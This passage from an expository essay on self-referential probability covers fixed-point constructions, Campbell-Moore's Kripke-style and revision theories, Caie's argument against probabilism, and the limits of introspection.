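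Their construction depends on a sequence that Joseph Miller discovered. If program n computes a number in [0, 1] from this sequence, and computes the same number however the sequence is written out, then that number is the sequence's nth term. To prove that the sequence exists, Bauer and Hanson give each candidate sequence a range of permitted values for each term. The range for the nth term is a single point if program n computes one definite number from the candidate, and may be wider otherwise. The ranges are convex and the graph of this assignment is closed, so a version of Kakutani's theorem gives a sequence that lies within its own ranges. Reflective oracles exist for much the same reason, since they too leave a value open where a program doesn't determine it.

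In both cases, the derivation of Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's uses a table built with Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. The 2017 post calls its own derivation circular for this reason. So far, Lawvere's theorem explains why the paradoxes resemble one another, but proving that the fixed points exist still takes Brouwer's theorem or one of its relatives.

### Probabilities without continuity

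Campbell-Moore finds a fixed point without using continuity. She extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages and leaves some of them without a value. Her version starts with a set of possible worlds. In each world, a reasoner assigns probabilities to all the worlds. At first no sentence about probability has a value. At each stage, "the probability of φ is at least α" becomes true in a world if the reasoner there gives a total probability of at least α to the worlds where φ is already true. It becomes false if the reasoner gives a total probability above 1 − α to the worlds where φ is already false. Otherwise it remains without a value.

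Suppose φ is true in one world, false in another and undecided in a third, each with probability 1/3. Then "the probability of φ is at least 0.3" is true, and the same claim with 0.7 is false. With 0.5 it is undecided, because it depends on whether φ is true in the third world.

Later stages add values but never withdraw them. This property, called monotonicity, guarantees that the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where another stage adds nothing. The proof needs no continuity, compactness or convexity. For a reasoner who knows her own probabilities, the liar sentence never gets a value, and we can say only that its probability lies between 0 and 1. The filled jump instead gives the single value 0.8 when the threshold is 0.8.

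These ranges satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition if the underlying probabilities are countably additive. But they don't obey all the usual laws of probability. Campbell-Moore notes in her thesis, *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), that the claim that the ancient liar is either true or not true does not get probability 1.

The thesis also develops a revision theory of probability, which keeps classical logic and the ordinary laws of probability and doesn't require a fixed point. It revises the probabilities repeatedly, in a sequence that continues past every finite stage. Applying the jump map at each stage would make the liar's probability keep alternating between 0 and 1. One version, which extends an idea of Hannes Leitgeb, instead sets a sentence's probability to the share of earlier stages at which it was true.

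For example, let the liar's threshold be 0.8 and its first probability 0. The sentence is then true, so the share is 1. That makes the sentence false at the next stage, and the share falls to 1/2. The sentence is true at the next three stages, which raises the share to 2/3, 3/4 and then 4/5, where the sentence becomes false again. The more stages there are, the less one stage can change the share, so the share converges to 0.8. Averaging smooths the jump, although the rule for the sentence's truth is still discontinuous.

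The drawback is that no single stage is clearly the correct one. Campbell-Moore also finds that the final stage of Leitgeb's construction fails the Gaifman condition as badly as Christiano's logic does.

### Exact access to one's own credences

In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie instead used the liar sentence to argue against probabilism, the view that rational credences, or degrees of belief, must obey the laws of probability. Suppose a reasoner has exact access to her own credences, and let π be the sentence that her credence in π is below 1/2. The argument that ruled out a closed-interval reflection principle applies to her too, so her credences must break those laws. We could also respond to this conflict by concluding that she lacks exact access.

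Caie argued that the usual defences of probabilism need revising when holding a credence in a claim affects whether the claim is true. Campbell-Moore's thesis adapts an example from Hilary Greaves, in which Alice will get a promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. Caie holds that Alice should compare credences only by how accurate each would be if she adopted it.

Let x be her credence that she will be promoted and y her credence that she won't, and measure inaccuracy by the sum of the squared errors. If x is below 1/2, she is promoted, and her inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y², which is above 1/4. If x is 1/2 or more, she isn't, and her inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)², which is lowest at x = 1/2 and y = 1, where it is 1/4. The most accurate credences therefore add up to 1.5. If they had to add up to 1, her inaccuracy would be at least 1/2.

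Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's criterion can also require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and that the credences it requires depend on how we measure inaccuracy. She suggests rejecting the criterion, and thinks an agent should instead judge possible credences from the perspective of her current ones. If Alice has a credence of 0.3 and knows it, she expects the promotion, so a credence of 1 looks best. Once her credence is 1, a credence of 0 looks best. This is the same jump map as before, and Campbell-Moore connects her proposal to the revision theory. She also argues that in this case an agent should not bet in line with her credences.

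Campbell-Moore addresses the conflict with exact access more directly in her 2015 paper. The usual principle of introspection is that if the probability of φ is at least α, the reasoner is certain that it is. She applies this only when it is true that the probability is at least α, where "true" means established by the staged evaluation. The evaluation never settles whether the probability of π is at least 1/2, so her principle doesn't require certainty either way. This makes introspection consistent, but only within her semantics, where the laws of probability are already weaker. She describes the open-interval principle as another approximate form of introspection, and it keeps the laws of probability intact.

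Exact access causes trouble even if we never compare credences with intermediate values such as 1/2. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) show that their minimal theory of self-referential probability also becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that whenever a sentence has a probability below 1, it is certain that its probability is below 1. The converse is inconsistent with the theory too. But we can consistently add that if it is certain that a sentence has probability 1, then it does. The consistency proof uses a model in which every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1.

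Cieśliński and his colleagues note that these results fit Timothy Williamson's view, defended on other grounds, that we are not always in a position to know our own mental states. If Williamson is right, reasoners have limited access to their own probabilities anyway, so a theory that includes this limit can be justified without a liar sentence.
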